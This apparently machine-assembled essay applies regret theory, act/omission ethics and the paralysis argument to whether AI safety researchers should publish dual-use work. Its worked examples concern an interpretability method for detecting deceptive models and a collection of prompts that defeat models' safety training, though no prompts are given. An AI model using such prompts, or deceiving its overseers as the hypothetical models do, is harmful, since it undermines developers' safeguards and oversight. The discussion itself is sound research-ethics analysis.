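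The second researcher thinks the world is already on course for an AI disaster. Like a coach who has just lost 4–0, she finds it strange to do nothing. She should worry about regretting inaction, because if she withholds the method and a deceptive model goes undetected, she'll wonder why she didn't at least try.

Regret aversion could lead the first researcher to withhold the method and the second to publish it, even though they expect the same consequences. It can therefore favor either acting or holding back. If fear of regret pushes the whole field towards inaction, that is probably because most researchers see inaction as normal or can defend it more easily.

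The experiment with professional opponents suggests that the second researcher should fear holding back most if she thinks current safety work is failing because people are using the wrong methods. If she thinks no available method would have done better, past failures give her less reason to try something new, and she should regret holding back less.

How far ahead a researcher imagines might also affect her choice. When she decides whether to publish a paper, she may picture the next few months, when she would find it painful to have caused harm. When she chooses a career, she may picture herself at seventy, wishing she had tried. She could then be too cautious about publishing papers and too eager to take jobs, though this prediction is weaker than the one about norms because the replications are mixed.

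A survey could test the prediction about norms by asking researchers which choice they consider normal and which mistake they would regret more. It would also need to ask how much harm they expect from each choice, since a researcher who thinks publishing is dangerous has a reason to fear it regardless of which choice she considers normal. If norms didn't predict regret among people with similar estimates of harm, norm theory would explain little about how safety researchers choose.

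## How can anticipated regret reverse a research decision?

Fear of regret can make a researcher withhold a paper that she expects to do more good than harm. For this to happen, something must make regret count more heavily against publishing than against withholding, since she might regret either choice.

### Regret theory

People often compare risky options by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Regret theory subtracts a penalty for the regret a person expects to feel. David Bell proposed it in 1982 in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published their own version the same year. Bell suggested that people who turn down the gamble with the best average payoff may be willing to give up some money to avoid regret, rather than making a mistake.

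A simple version of the theory is:

worth of an option = expected value − k × expected regret

Regret here is the gap between the result a person got and the best result she could have had. The weight k is how much she minds each unit of regret.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to publish an interpretability method. She thinks there is a 60% chance that publishing would do 10 units of good, by helping people catch deceptive models, and a 40% chance that it would do 8 units of harm, by speeding up capabilities research. Withholding the method changes nothing. These numbers are invented, but they let us calculate how much regret it would take to change her mind.

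| | Method helps (60%) | Method harms (40%) | Expected value | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | +10, no regret | −8, regret of 8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Withhold | 0, regret of 10 | 0, no regret | 0 | 6 |

Without regret, publishing is better by 2.8. If she minds regret equally after either choice, publishing is worth 2.8 − 3.2k and withholding is worth −6k, so publishing is better by 2.8(1 + k). With a k of 1, its advantage doubles to 5.6. A researcher who minds regret in this way therefore has more reason to publish than one who never feels it.

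This happens because the penalty counts the same gains and losses a second time. She could regret each unit of harm done by publishing and each unit of good lost by withholding. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023) point out in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain* that regret theory makes the same predictions as expected utility theory when regret grows in proportion to what a person missed.

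### Regretting only the action

Now suppose the researcher would regret a harmful publication but not a harmful omission, which is an extreme form of the action effect. Withholding is then worth 0 and publishing is still worth 2.8 − 3.2k, so she withholds the method once k exceeds 0.875.

With a weight that large, her own regret over a harm matters to her almost as much as the harm itself. Few researchers would defend this if the harm were a disaster affecting thousands of people, but someone could choose this way without noticing.

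The weight on regret about publishing has to be even larger if she would also regret withholding the method. If she gives regret about withholding a weight of 1, she withholds the method only when regret about publishing has a weight above 2.75. Close decisions are easier to reverse. If she thought the method had a 50% chance of helping, publishing would be better by only 1 unit, and a weight of 0.25 on regret about publishing would be enough to stop her if she felt no regret about withholding.

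The same reasoning can lead someone to publish a harmful paper. Suppose the chances are reversed, so the method has a 40% chance of helping and a 60% chance of doing harm. Publishing now has an expected value of −0.8. A researcher who would regret only a missed chance to help will publish anyway if she gives that regret a weight above 0.2. Blame from others could add to the penalty on either choice.

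### Missing feedback

A researcher who minds both kinds of regret equally may still withhold a useful method if she expects never to learn what it would have achieved. Bell's 1983 paper *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* discusses cases where people never find out how the rejected option would have turned out.

Let q be the chance that she learns what she lost by withholding a helpful method. She might learn this if, for example, another team published the same method and caught a deceptive model with it. If she feels regret only when she finds out, her expected regret from withholding falls from 6 to 6q. Assume for now that she would always find out if publishing did harm.

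With a k of 2 for both choices, publishing is worth 2.8 − 6.4 = −3.6 to her and withholding is worth −12q, so she withholds the method if q is below 0.30. If she has only a 10% chance of learning what she lost, withholding is worth −1.2 to her, and she chooses it even though publishing is better for the world by 2.8.

A higher k raises this threshold, but only to about 0.53. If her chance of learning what was lost by withholding is higher than that, she publishes no matter how much she dislikes regret.

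This result depends heavily on the assumption that she would always find out about harm. If she had only a 40% chance of tracing a dangerous model back to her paper, publishing would be worth 0.24, and she would publish even if she could never learn what benefit she had lost by withholding. Uncertainty about a paper's effects therefore favours secrecy only when the harm from publishing is easier to discover than the benefit lost by withholding.

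There is good evidence that the feedback people expect affects their choices. In the gambling experiments in *Consequences of regret aversion* (Zeelenberg et al., 1996), people tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn whatever they chose. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) describes a similar result from a 1995 bargaining experiment by Larrick and Boles. Job recruits negotiated a signing bonus while holding an alternative of uncertain value. Some would learn its value only if the negotiation failed, while others would learn it regardless. Recruits were more likely to accept a low offer when accepting meant they would never learn the alternative's value.

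Other experiments have found effects of feedback outside gambling. *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2* (1997) reports such effects in investment decisions and in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Inman and Zeelenberg found that consumers chose a risky option more often when they expected to learn how it turned out, and that the effect grew as switching became more costly. This may matter for publishing, which is very hard to reverse.

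Zeelenberg and Pieters also studied real decisions about two Dutch lotteries in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*. The four studies extended the earlier findings on anticipated regret to people who weren't students. In the State Lottery, people buy a numbered ticket, so someone who doesn't play has no number to check. In the Postcode Lottery, a person's postcode is their number, so someone who doesn't play can still learn that they would have won. A safety researcher who withholds a paper is usually more like someone who skips the State Lottery, because they don't find out what would have happened if they had published it.

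Expected feedback may have less influence when one option is clearly better. In the original gambling experiments, the two gambles were equally attractive, so a small amount of regret could determine the choice. *Regret in Experience-Based Decisions* gave 52 people repeated choices between a safer and a riskier option and showed them both results each time. The riskier option did better on 80% of draws, so choosing it made regret less likely. People strongly preferred it when both options had the same expected value, but less strongly when the safer option's expected value was higher. Likewise, a researcher who expects a method to do a lot of good may publish it even though she might regret it.

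### Curiosity and imagined losses

*Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious problem for the feedback explanation. In its first two experiments, 80 and 95 people chose between a sure number of points and a gamble. They saw the result of the option they had chosen in some blocks of ten choices, and no results in others.

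This is close to the researcher's situation, because withholding has a known result and she can see what publishing does only if she publishes. If regret were the main influence, people should have avoided the gamble in blocks that showed its result, because they would learn when the sure points would have been better. In blocks without results, they could have gambled without learning that they had lost.

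Instead, people gambled more when they would see the result. In the second experiment, where they knew beforehand whether results would appear, feedback roughly doubled the odds of choosing the gamble. The effect was present from the first choice in a block, so learning from that block's results can't explain it. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the effect to curiosity. They think anticipated regret matters more when people see the results of both options, and seeing both also made people take more risks.

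Curiosity could therefore push the researcher to publish, since that is the only way to find out what her method does. It is hard to say how strongly, because the participants were playing for points and made 240 choices each, whereas she may spend years on one paper and may not want to learn that it caused a disaster.

The model also assumes that people don't regret losses they never discover. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. People chose a face from blurred photographs and then saw their choice clearly. Some also saw their second choice clearly. Those whose second choice stayed blurred regretted their decision more and expected that face to be more attractive, so they may have regretted passing up an option that was better in their imagination than in reality.

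A researcher could do the same with a method she has withheld, picturing all the deceptive models it might have caught. In the example with a k of 2 and no feedback, she publishes if the loss she imagines would hurt more than a known loss of 1.8 units. Publishing has an expected value of 2.8, so regret over giving up that average benefit would be enough to make her publish.

### When large regrets hurt more

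So far the penalty has grown in proportion to the loss, which means a loss of 50 units causes ten times as much regret as a loss of 5. Regret theory usually assumes that the larger loss causes more than ten times as much. This disproportionate regret can make someone withhold a useful paper even if she minds actions and omissions equally and always finds out what she missed.

Suppose another researcher has collected prompts that get past the safety training of AI models. She thinks there is a 96% chance that publishing them would do 3 units of good, by helping developers fix weaknesses, and a 4% chance that it would do 50 units of harm, by helping an attacker. The expected value of publishing is (0.96 × 3) − (0.04 × 50), or +0.88 units.

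If she squares each possible regret before averaging, the average is 0.04 × 2,500, or 100, for publishing and 0.96 × 9, or 8.64, for withholding. With a weight of c on this average, publishing is worth 0.88 − 100c and withholding is worth −8.64c, so she keeps the prompts private once c exceeds about 0.0096.

This weight looks tiny only because it multiplies the square of her regret. At 0.0096, a regret of 3 units counts for less than 0.1, while a regret of 50 counts for about 24. She still has to treat her regret over the disaster as about half as important as the disaster itself.

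Squaring regret can also favour publishing. Withholding the interpretability method carries the largest possible regret, so a squared penalty strengthens the case for publishing it. The penalty could also lead a researcher to publish a paper with a 96% chance of doing 3 units of harm and a 4% chance of doing 50 units of good. The paper would do more harm than good on average, but she would be trying to avoid the regret of missing the breakthrough.

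Andersson and colleagues tested whether large regrets hurt disproportionately by having 1,004 online participants choose between lotteries over money or hypothetical medical treatments. They first found a series of outcomes that each participant considered equally far apart in value. They then asked participants to balance a likely advantage of one step in one lottery against a larger but less likely advantage in the other.

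Suppose the one-rung advantage has a probability of 75% and the larger advantage 25%. If a participant finds the two lotteries equally good, the larger advantage must count three times as much as the one-rung advantage. It will be three rungs high if the participant's regret grows in proportion to the advantage, and fewer than three if they find large regrets especially painful.

Most individuals didn't fit the usual assumption, even though the combined results appeared to support it. For a substantial share, large regrets tended to hurt less than proportionately. Such a person would have even more reason to publish the prompts. Results were similar for decisions about money and health.

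The squared penalty is therefore an example of how some people might choose, and we shouldn't assume most researchers feel this way. But the participants weren't thinking about anything like an AI disaster, and people may react differently to a loss on that scale.

### Minimax regret

All these calculations depend on probabilities that a researcher may not trust. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed a rule called minimax regret that doesn't require probabilities. A person using it finds the largest regret that each option could lead to, then chooses the option for which it is smallest.

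For the interpretability method, the largest possible regret is 8 if the researcher publishes and 10 if she withholds, so she publishes. For the prompts, it is 50 if she publishes and 3 if she withholds, so she withholds. A more pessimistic rule, which compares only the worst results, would lead her to withhold in both cases because withholding never gives a result below 0. Minimax regret also counts the good that withholding could prevent.

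Bonanno explains that the rule is meant for people who can't assign probabilities at all. For people who can, ignoring the probabilities may lead to terrible choices. Someone following the rule would publish the interpretability method even if it had a 99% chance of doing harm, and would withhold the prompts even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

Most researchers have some idea of the probabilities but don't know them exactly. They can check a decision by asking how wrong an estimate would have to be to change it. Publishing the interpretability method has a positive expected value if its chance of helping is above 44%, so an estimate of 60% leaves some room for error. Publishing the prompts has a positive expected value only if the chance of disaster is below about 5.7%. The researcher's estimate is 4%, but probably no one could reliably tell 4% from 6% in such a case. That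 uncertainty gives her a good reason to consider withholding the prompts, even if she ignores how she would feel afterwards.

Savage's rule assumes that people eventually learn what every option would have led to. Bonanno changes it for cases where they don't, on the assumption that people feel regret only if they know another option would have been better. He uses an example with three options, whose payoffs depend on which of three states the world is in:

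| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $2 |
| Option B | $1 | $30 | $1 |
| Option C | $4 | $18 | $7 |

If people always learn the state, the largest possible regret is $20 for A, $9 for B and $12 for C, so the rule selects B. If they learn only their own payoff, someone who chose A and received $10 can't tell whether she was in state 1, where A was best, or state 2, where another option would have paid $30, so she feels no regret. The largest possible regret for A is then $5, in state 3, and the rule selects A.

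Bonanno gives the example of a researcher whose paper is accepted by a journal and who never learns whether a more prestigious one would have taken it. A researcher who withholds her interpretability method learns even less, because she sees the same result whether the method would have helped or harmed. Under Bonanno's version of Savage's rule, withholding carries no regret, while publishing can still lead to a regret of 8, so she should withhold the method. This reverses the choice she would make under Savage's original rule.

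She should use Savage's version if she wants to reduce the risk from AI, because a deceptive model does the same damage whether or not she ever learns that her method would have caught it. Bonanno's version describes how to avoid painful knowledge.

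## Why are harmful acts blamed more than harmful omissions, and is that a mistake?

Compared with harmful omissions, harmful acts usually look more like causes, seem more deliberate and leave clearer evidence. These differences explain much of the extra blame and sometimes justify it. But people also choose omissions to escape blame, even when this leaves everyone worse off. So a researcher who withholds a paper may be following a moral principle or only protecting herself.

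### Cause, intention and evidence

Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many patterns in moral judgement come from the ordinary ways people work out what caused an event and what someone intended. On this account, people can excuse omissions without having a moral rule about them. They blame a man who pushes a woman into a river more than a man who fails to pull her out, because the push looks more like the cause.

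It is hard to single out one omission as the cause of a harm, partly because there are so many omissions. If some plants die because nobody watered them, everyone in the world failed to water them. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that people narrow the list by looking for a broken rule. If Bob promised to water the plants, people consider his failure more of a cause than anyone else's. A researcher who withholds a useful method has usually broken no such rule. Her case is more like Bob's if she promised the method to a funder, or if her job is to check models for deception.

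Omissions also seem less deliberate than acts, and it is often hard to prove that an omission was deliberate. Handfield and colleagues give the example of an air traffic controller who doesn't warn a pilot about a collision. She may have been unconscious, and there would probably be no evidence either way. But if she had given the pilot a misleading message, the aircraft's voice recorder would have recorded it.

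DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, tested whether evidence of a choice affects how harshly people judge omissions. Some wrongdoers opted out of a rescue by pressing a button, which clearly had no effect on the victim but proved that they had made a choice. Participants judged them as harshly as those who had directly caused a death.

A committee that records its decision to withhold a paper leaves the same kind of proof. If the result carries over, its members should expect more blame for a harmful omission than a researcher who never wrote up her method would get. That gives people who fear blame a bad reason to keep such decisions informal.

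### Choosing omissions to escape condemnation

If onlookers blame omissions less, anyone who wants to avoid blame has a reason to prefer them. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban tested this in *The omission strategy* with 225 online participants playing for real money. One player, the owner, had a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10¢ or 90¢ of it. If the taker did nothing, a computer program destroyed 15¢ and gave the taker the other 85¢. In one version, a third person with no stake in the outcome could then fine the taker up to 30¢.

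| Taker's choice | Taker gets | Owner gets | Average fine | Taker keeps after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10¢ | 10¢ | 90¢ | 2.8¢ | 7.2¢ |
| Take 90¢ | 90¢ | 10¢ | 20.8¢ | 69.2¢ |
| Let the time run out | 85¢ | 0¢ | 14.4¢ | 70.6¢ |

Before any fine, both players get less if the taker lets time run out than if the taker takes 90¢. Still, 28% of takers let time run out when nobody could fine them, and 51% did when somebody could. In a second experiment with 186 people, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% without a possible fine to 49% with one.

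The third option seems to have been attractive because it required doing nothing. In a follow-up to the first experiment, takers could reach the 85¢ outcome only by actively choosing it. When they faced a fine, 15% chose it, compared with 6% when they didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The third parties now fined that outcome 29.9¢ on average, more than they fined taking 90¢.

Letting the time run out earned takers slightly more after fines than taking 90¢, but participants' predictions don't explain why takers chose it. Afterwards, participants guessed that most third parties would deduct about 23¢ for taking 90¢ and 21¢ for running out of time. If those guesses had been right, taking 90¢ would have earned the taker 3¢ more than running out of time. The guesses came from everyone in the game, so the takers may have expected something different. Or some takers may have cared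 about condemnation as well as money.

Third parties rated taking 90¢ as more wrong than letting the time run out, with averages of 5.5 and 4.3 on a 7-point scale. The owners' average ratings, 4.6 and 4.4, did not clearly differ. People harmed by a model that nobody checked might likewise care less than onlookers do about whether the harm came from an act or an omission.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban conclude that choosing omissions is a strategy and that psychologists are wrong to call it a bias. Jonathan Baron, who helped run many of the original experiments on omission bias, disagreed in a blog post, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). He pointed out that a player can run out of time because they are confused or find it hard to decide. Third parties may have fined these players less because the harm seemed less intentional, and the experiments didn't check for this.

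Baron also thought the theory failed for vaccination, where parents are more likely to face punishment for refusing a vaccine than for accepting one. And if people choose omissions only because others judge omissions leniently, that leniency still needs an explanation.

His objections count against the idea that fear of punishment explains omission bias in general. They count less against the narrower finding that more people let the time run out when someone could punish them, though the threat may also have made some people hesitate until the 15 seconds were up.

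### Is it easier to punish acts?

One possible reason people blame harmful omissions less than harmful acts is that omissions take more effort to punish. If there is litter on a beach, probably one person dropped it and dozens walked past without picking it up. A community can keep the beach clean by punishing either the litterer or the people who walked past, but punishing the litterer takes far less effort.

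Handfield and colleagues tested this idea on 210 people in groups of five. In each round, some players could press a red button to gain 40 units of laboratory money, which would cost a victim 120. Others could then pay 40 units to press a green button that restored the victim's money. If the victim still lost money, a bystander could propose fines for anyone who had contributed to the loss, and the victim could accept or reject them. The bystander and victim paid one unit for every three they took away in fines.

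In one version, the harm required one person to press red and two to leave green alone. In the other, it required two people to press red and one to leave green alone, so fining the single omitter was the cheaper way to discourage the harm. Even so, 32 of 37 groups in that version proposed larger fines for acts on average. Bystanders spent slightly less on punishing people who shared responsibility with someone else, but this effect was about half as large as the preference for punishing acts.

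Views about fairness predicted the fines better. Of the players, 51% thought it fairer to punish the harmful act, 30% thought punishing either was equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. Handfield and colleagues estimated that a player who saw no difference in fairness would spend 0.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while a player who saw the largest possible difference would spend 2.6 units more. They asked players about fairness after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

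In a second study, with 138 people, every harm required two acts and two omissions. All 23 groups proposed larger fines for the acts than for the omissions. Players also agreed more strongly that the act of pressing red had caused the loss (5.3 out of 7) than that the omission of leaving green alone had (4.4). These causal judgements were not clearly linked to the fines, but 23 groups were too few to rule out a link.

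Many players punished omissions too. In the first study, 110 people proposed a fine when they could have fined both kinds of player, and 86 of them fined an omitter at least once. Handfield and colleagues suggest that the game was unfamiliar enough for people to disagree about its rules. Everyone could also see who had not pressed the green button, whereas people can rarely see who has kept research private.

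### Accountable decision-makers

Regulators face a similar problem when deciding whether to approve a drug. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to judge a drug that would save some patients and harm others through side effects. People were especially unwilling to accept its risks if it wasn't yet on the market and if they felt accountable for the decision.

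When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable people were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so laziness doesn't explain their behavior. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the results to a combination of loss aversion and blame avoidance. Approving the drug would create identifiable victims, and those who approved it would have to answer to them.

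They were cautious about calling this a bias, since a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another. For example, an official who approves a drug that kills 50 people may lose the public's trust and, as a result, the power to approve other drugs.

Accountability doesn't always make people cautious. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) proposes that people who know their audience's views and haven't committed to a position take the easy course of saying what the audience will accept. A researcher who answers to colleagues worried about capabilities may then lean towards withholding results, while one who answers to a university department that counts publications may lean towards publishing. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision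 Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) reviews the research and concludes that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

In AI safety, researchers are easier to blame for publishing than for withholding, because publishing leaves a record. A published paper carries its authors' names and a date, and anyone who builds on it will probably cite it. If an attacker uses the paper, a journalist can find the authors in minutes. If a deceptive model goes undetected because someone withheld a method, nobody will know whom to ask, and hundreds of other researchers also failed to publish that method.

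### Could the asymmetry be right?

Some philosophers think harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, not just blamed more, even if nobody finds out. In a standard example from Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the rising tide, and the only route is a narrow path with someone on it who can't get out of the way in time. Most people think you must not run that person over, even though the five will die if you stop.

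MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) explain in *The Paralysis Argument* that two principles support the verdict that it is wrong to drive on to save five people if doing so kills one. The first is the doing/allowing distinction, which makes killing the one worse than letting the five die. But driving on would also actively save the five, so the verdict needs a second principle, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount.

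The second principle matters most for publishing, because the same paper can help some people and harm others. In the earlier example, publishing the interpretability method had an expected good of 6 units and an expected harm of 3.2. A researcher who counts harm double gets 6 − 6.4, or −0.4, and withholds the method. Regret aversion could lead her to the same choice, but the principle would still apply if she were guaranteed that nobody could ever trace the harm to her.

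There are also practical reasons to blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. A rule against releasing prompts that defeat a model's safety training is fairly easy to follow and check, and other people can plan around it. A rule that requires researchers to publish whatever does more good than harm depends on each author's private estimate, and authors tend to think well of their own work. Prohibitions also leave people free to live their lives, because avoiding many harmful acts takes much less time than carrying out many useful projects.

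A third argument is that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves cause, which can require them to act as well as to hold back. *Letting Climate Change* discusses cases of "letting oneself do harm", in which someone fails to stop a harm that their own conduct is bringing about. It treats these as unusual cases of allowing harm, and argues that the person's own agency gives them an additional reason to step in. For example, if a researcher learned that criminals were using a tool she had released, and she could write a fix, she would have a stronger duty to do so than a colleague who had nothing to do with the tool.

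Consequentialists, who judge choices by their outcomes, reply that the victims have no reason to care about any of this. Someone killed by a deceptive model loses as much as someone killed by a model that the paper made possible. If withholding the method leads to more deaths, the researcher has avoided causing deaths herself by letting more people die. Consequentialists can still support rules against dangerous releases, because such rules prevent harm, but they would drop a rule that stopped doing so.

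The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell adds in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) that intuitions against doing harm may mostly reflect how noticeable the harm is. People give much more weight to a victim they can see or touch than to unknown people in the distant future. If he is right, the woman on the path seems special because we can picture her.

That explanation doesn't refute the principle, since an intuition can have a psychological cause and still be correct. But if a researcher worried a lot about one scandal she could picture and very little about a larger harm spread across strangers, that would be a reason for suspicion.

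### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen raise a different problem for people who give extra weight to the harm they do. They argue that anyone who takes the principle seriously should do almost nothing:

1. Almost everything we do has enormous effects that we can't foresee. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child is born. That child will affect other people, including whom they meet and when they have children of their own.
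2. Some of these effects will be terrible and others wonderful. People who would not otherwise have existed will cause fatal car crashes and prevent others. We have no reason to expect more benefits than harms.
3. If we drive to the shop, we bring these effects about. If we sit still at home, we merely allow whatever happens.
4. Harm that we do counts for more than harm that we allow, and for more than an equal benefit. The good effects of driving therefore don't cancel the bad ones.
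5. The unforeseeable effects are far larger than the foreseeable ones, so a pint of milk, or even a child's life, can't tip the balance back.
6. We should therefore do as little as possible.

Suppose the trip eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. A consequentialist thinks the deaths caused and prevented cancel out, and buys the milk. Someone who counts each death caused as twice as important as each death prevented thinks the trip is as bad as 1,000 deaths with nothing to offset them.

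MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the benefits we bring about don't count for as much extra as the harms we do, so they don't offset the extra weight given to harms. In their example, you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. Clearly you should hand it over, but if doing good counted for as much extra as doing harm, you might have to save the one yourself.

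They think it is absurd to conclude that people should sit still until they starve, so something in the ordinary view of harm has to change.

### Ways out, and what they imply for research

The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects nobody could foresee are usually irrelevant to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate the effects that matter from those that don't, because a chance small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large to ignore when a million are. If Lenman is right, a safety researcher can stop worrying that a reader will stay up late with her paper and crash his car the next day. But anyone can foresee that criminals might use prompts that defeat safety training, so that harm is still relevant to whether she may publish them.

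Another proposal is that we don't do harm when the harm reaches the victim through someone else's free choice. This would largely excuse researchers, since a paper harms people mainly through what its readers decide to do. MacAskill and Mogensen test the proposal with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. He knows that the dictator will use them to murder civilians, and that a competitor will make the sale if he refuses. Most people think he should refuse, so the dictator's choice doesn't seem to excuse him.

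The trader's refusal would save nobody, yet the sale still seems wrong. If that intuition is correct, the common defence that "someone else would have published it" doesn't fully excuse releasing something dangerous. A consequentialist would reject the intuition unless refusing delayed the weapons or discouraged other traders.

Unlike the trader, a researcher publishes to everyone, and most of her readers may use the work well. That lowers the harm she should expect from each reader, but she can't treat the remaining harm as entirely other people's responsibility. A long causal chain doesn't excuse her either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, and pressing a button on it leaves a member of the audience dead. Whoever presses the button has killed someone, however complicated the machinery is.

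Chappell considers a possible solution that David O'Brien suggested, based on the doctrine of double effect. The special rule against doing harm would cover only harm that we intend or use as a means. We could weigh harm that we merely foresee against the benefits in the ordinary way. A researcher who publishes an interpretability method doesn't intend anyone to misuse it, so she would be free to publish if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harm.

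This avoids paralysis, but double effect can't easily explain why the arms trader should refuse to sell. He doesn't intend the murders either, since he only wants the money, and his sale adds no deaths because the dictator would buy the weapons anyway. As Chappell notes, the doctrine also doesn't easily rule out running someone over as a side effect of driving to save five people.

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) offers a more promising solution for research. She argues that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when, judged beforehand, the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. Driving to the shop is as likely to save any particular stranger in the distant future as to kill them, so its unforeseeable effects don't count against it. Releasing prompts that help fraudsters does increase some people's risk, so doing that harm is still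 worse than allowing it.

The interpretability method is harder to classify. If its main effect is to lower the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, everyone's overall risk falls, and the researcher has no special reason to withhold it. But it also creates a new danger from more capable models. Someone who judges each danger separately could say that she has increased people's risk of one kind of harm and must give that increase extra weight.

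MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar idea, that an act is justified if everyone is at least as well off in expectation. They describe an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this would save more patients on board. They think a town shouldn't buy the ambulance, even though it might make everyone there safer. Readers who would buy it should have little objection to publishing the method.

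MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred answer is that people may act if they are trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, because the benefits they aim for are then as large as the unforeseeable harms. Research meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would seem to qualify. A large enough benefit can outweigh harm even when the harm counts extra. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* explains that the principle that forbids killing one person to save three can still permit killing one to save billions. But MacAskill and Mogensen's answer implies that nearly everything else a person does would also have to serve the long-term future, which few people would accept.

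### Principle and self-protection

A researcher can defensibly give extra weight to harm she would help cause, as long as she can foresee it and her work would make some people less safe than they would otherwise be. The paralysis argument is a good reason for these limits, but the arms trader example gives us reason not to drop the principle just because someone else makes the final choice. Consequentialists will still reject the extra weight, and the experiments can't settle that dispute.

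The principle also has to apply when it is inconvenient. Someone who withholds a paper because readers might misuse it should also worry about misuse of the software she releases and the models she helps train. If her earlier work is already causing harm, she should accept a stronger duty to fix it.

Much of the comfort of withholding a paper has nothing to do with this principle. An unpublished paper has no authors to blame, and outsiders can't tell whether it was withheld after careful thought or simply forgotten. Neither fact makes anyone safer, and neither does handing the decision to a committee only so that someone else has to sign it.

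To check her own motives, she could borrow from the button experiment and imagine announcing, under her own name, that she has a method which might detect deceptive models and is keeping it private because she thinks it would do more harm than good or would wrongly put people at risk. Sometimes a real announcement would be dangerous because it would tell others what to look for. But if she would withhold the method only as long as nobody knew she had it, she is mainly protecting herself from blame.

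## Does fear of regret lead safety researchers to leave useful work undone?

Some safety researchers hold back work because they fear speeding up AI. It is much harder to show that they are wrong to do so, or that fear of regret is the reason. Other safety researchers helped develop techniques that made AI more powerful, and stood to gain money, prestige and influence from it.

### Three kinds of withdrawal

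The fullest case that safety researchers hold back too much is *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 essay by the LessWrong user 307th. Timelines are estimates of how soon someone will build AI that matches or surpasses people, and alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. 307th argues that people who worry about AI risk have become so afraid of shortening timelines that they now prioritize avoiding this over making AI go well.

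307th doesn't oppose every way of slowing AI down. A law can slow down all companies, and the leading developers could agree to pause together. The essay is about "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI risk give up work while everyone else carries on. 307th describes three kinds:

- refusing to work on capabilities
- avoiding alignment research that might help capabilities, or keeping its results private
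- staying away from anything connected to AI, such as investing in AI start-ups or building apps that use language models

If everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to work on capabilities, people who don't worry about it will build the most powerful systems. 307th adds that companies concerned about AI risk also employ alignment researchers. If those companies shut down, the field would have fewer jobs, and it already has more qualified applicants than positions. The remaining researchers would have less computing power and less access to the newest models, and the engineers building those models would have little interest in their results.

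Governments might also stop listening to warnings about AI risk. In 2023, many AI scientists signed a public statement about the risk from AI, and 307th points out that the organisers put famous capabilities researchers at the top of the list. If young scientists who worry about AI risk avoid capabilities research, no such researchers will be left to sign the next statement. If a government then asks the leading experts whether to pause AI development, they will tell it not to.

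Alignment research could suffer if researchers avoid ideas that might also advance capabilities. People probably need to know how to build a general intelligence to work out how to build a safe one. 307th therefore expects the most promising alignment ideas to also help advance capabilities, so a researcher who drops every such idea may be left with ones that don't work. Staying away from AI altogether does less harm in each case, but it leaves fewer people in start-ups and online AI communities who will take the risk seriously when it comes up.

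The essay is less convincing about how often people withdraw. Most of its examples are of people giving advice, and 307th doesn't show how many followed it. Some of the advice is also milder than the essay's charge. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, asked people to stop advancing capabilities for its own sake, but made an exception for those who do it as an unwanted side effect of alignment research. He also said he still supported interpretability research, though he encouraged researchers to keep it private if it could greatly advance capabilities.

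307th calls the slowdown from withdrawal minor, but doesn't estimate how long it would last or how valuable it would be. A reader could agree with the essay about every drawback of withdrawal and still favour it if she thought even a short delay might prevent a disaster.

*A note about differential technological development* gives a simple model in which a short delay can decide whether research finishes in time. Some research goes faster when more people join in, but other research has to go step by step because each result depends on the one before. In the model, powerful AI is 26 years away, and bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even in return for 900 years' worth of research that people can do in parallel. For example, if the step-by-step work took 25 years, people could finish it in 26 years but not in 24.

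If the model is roughly right, a researcher has a good reason to turn down work that would do a lot for safety. But hardly any single project could bring powerful AI forward by two years. A paper that brought it forward by a week would contribute less than 1% of that, though about a hundred such papers would add up to the full two years. So the argument is a stronger reason for the field to be careful than for one researcher to abandon one paper.

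### Weighing each case

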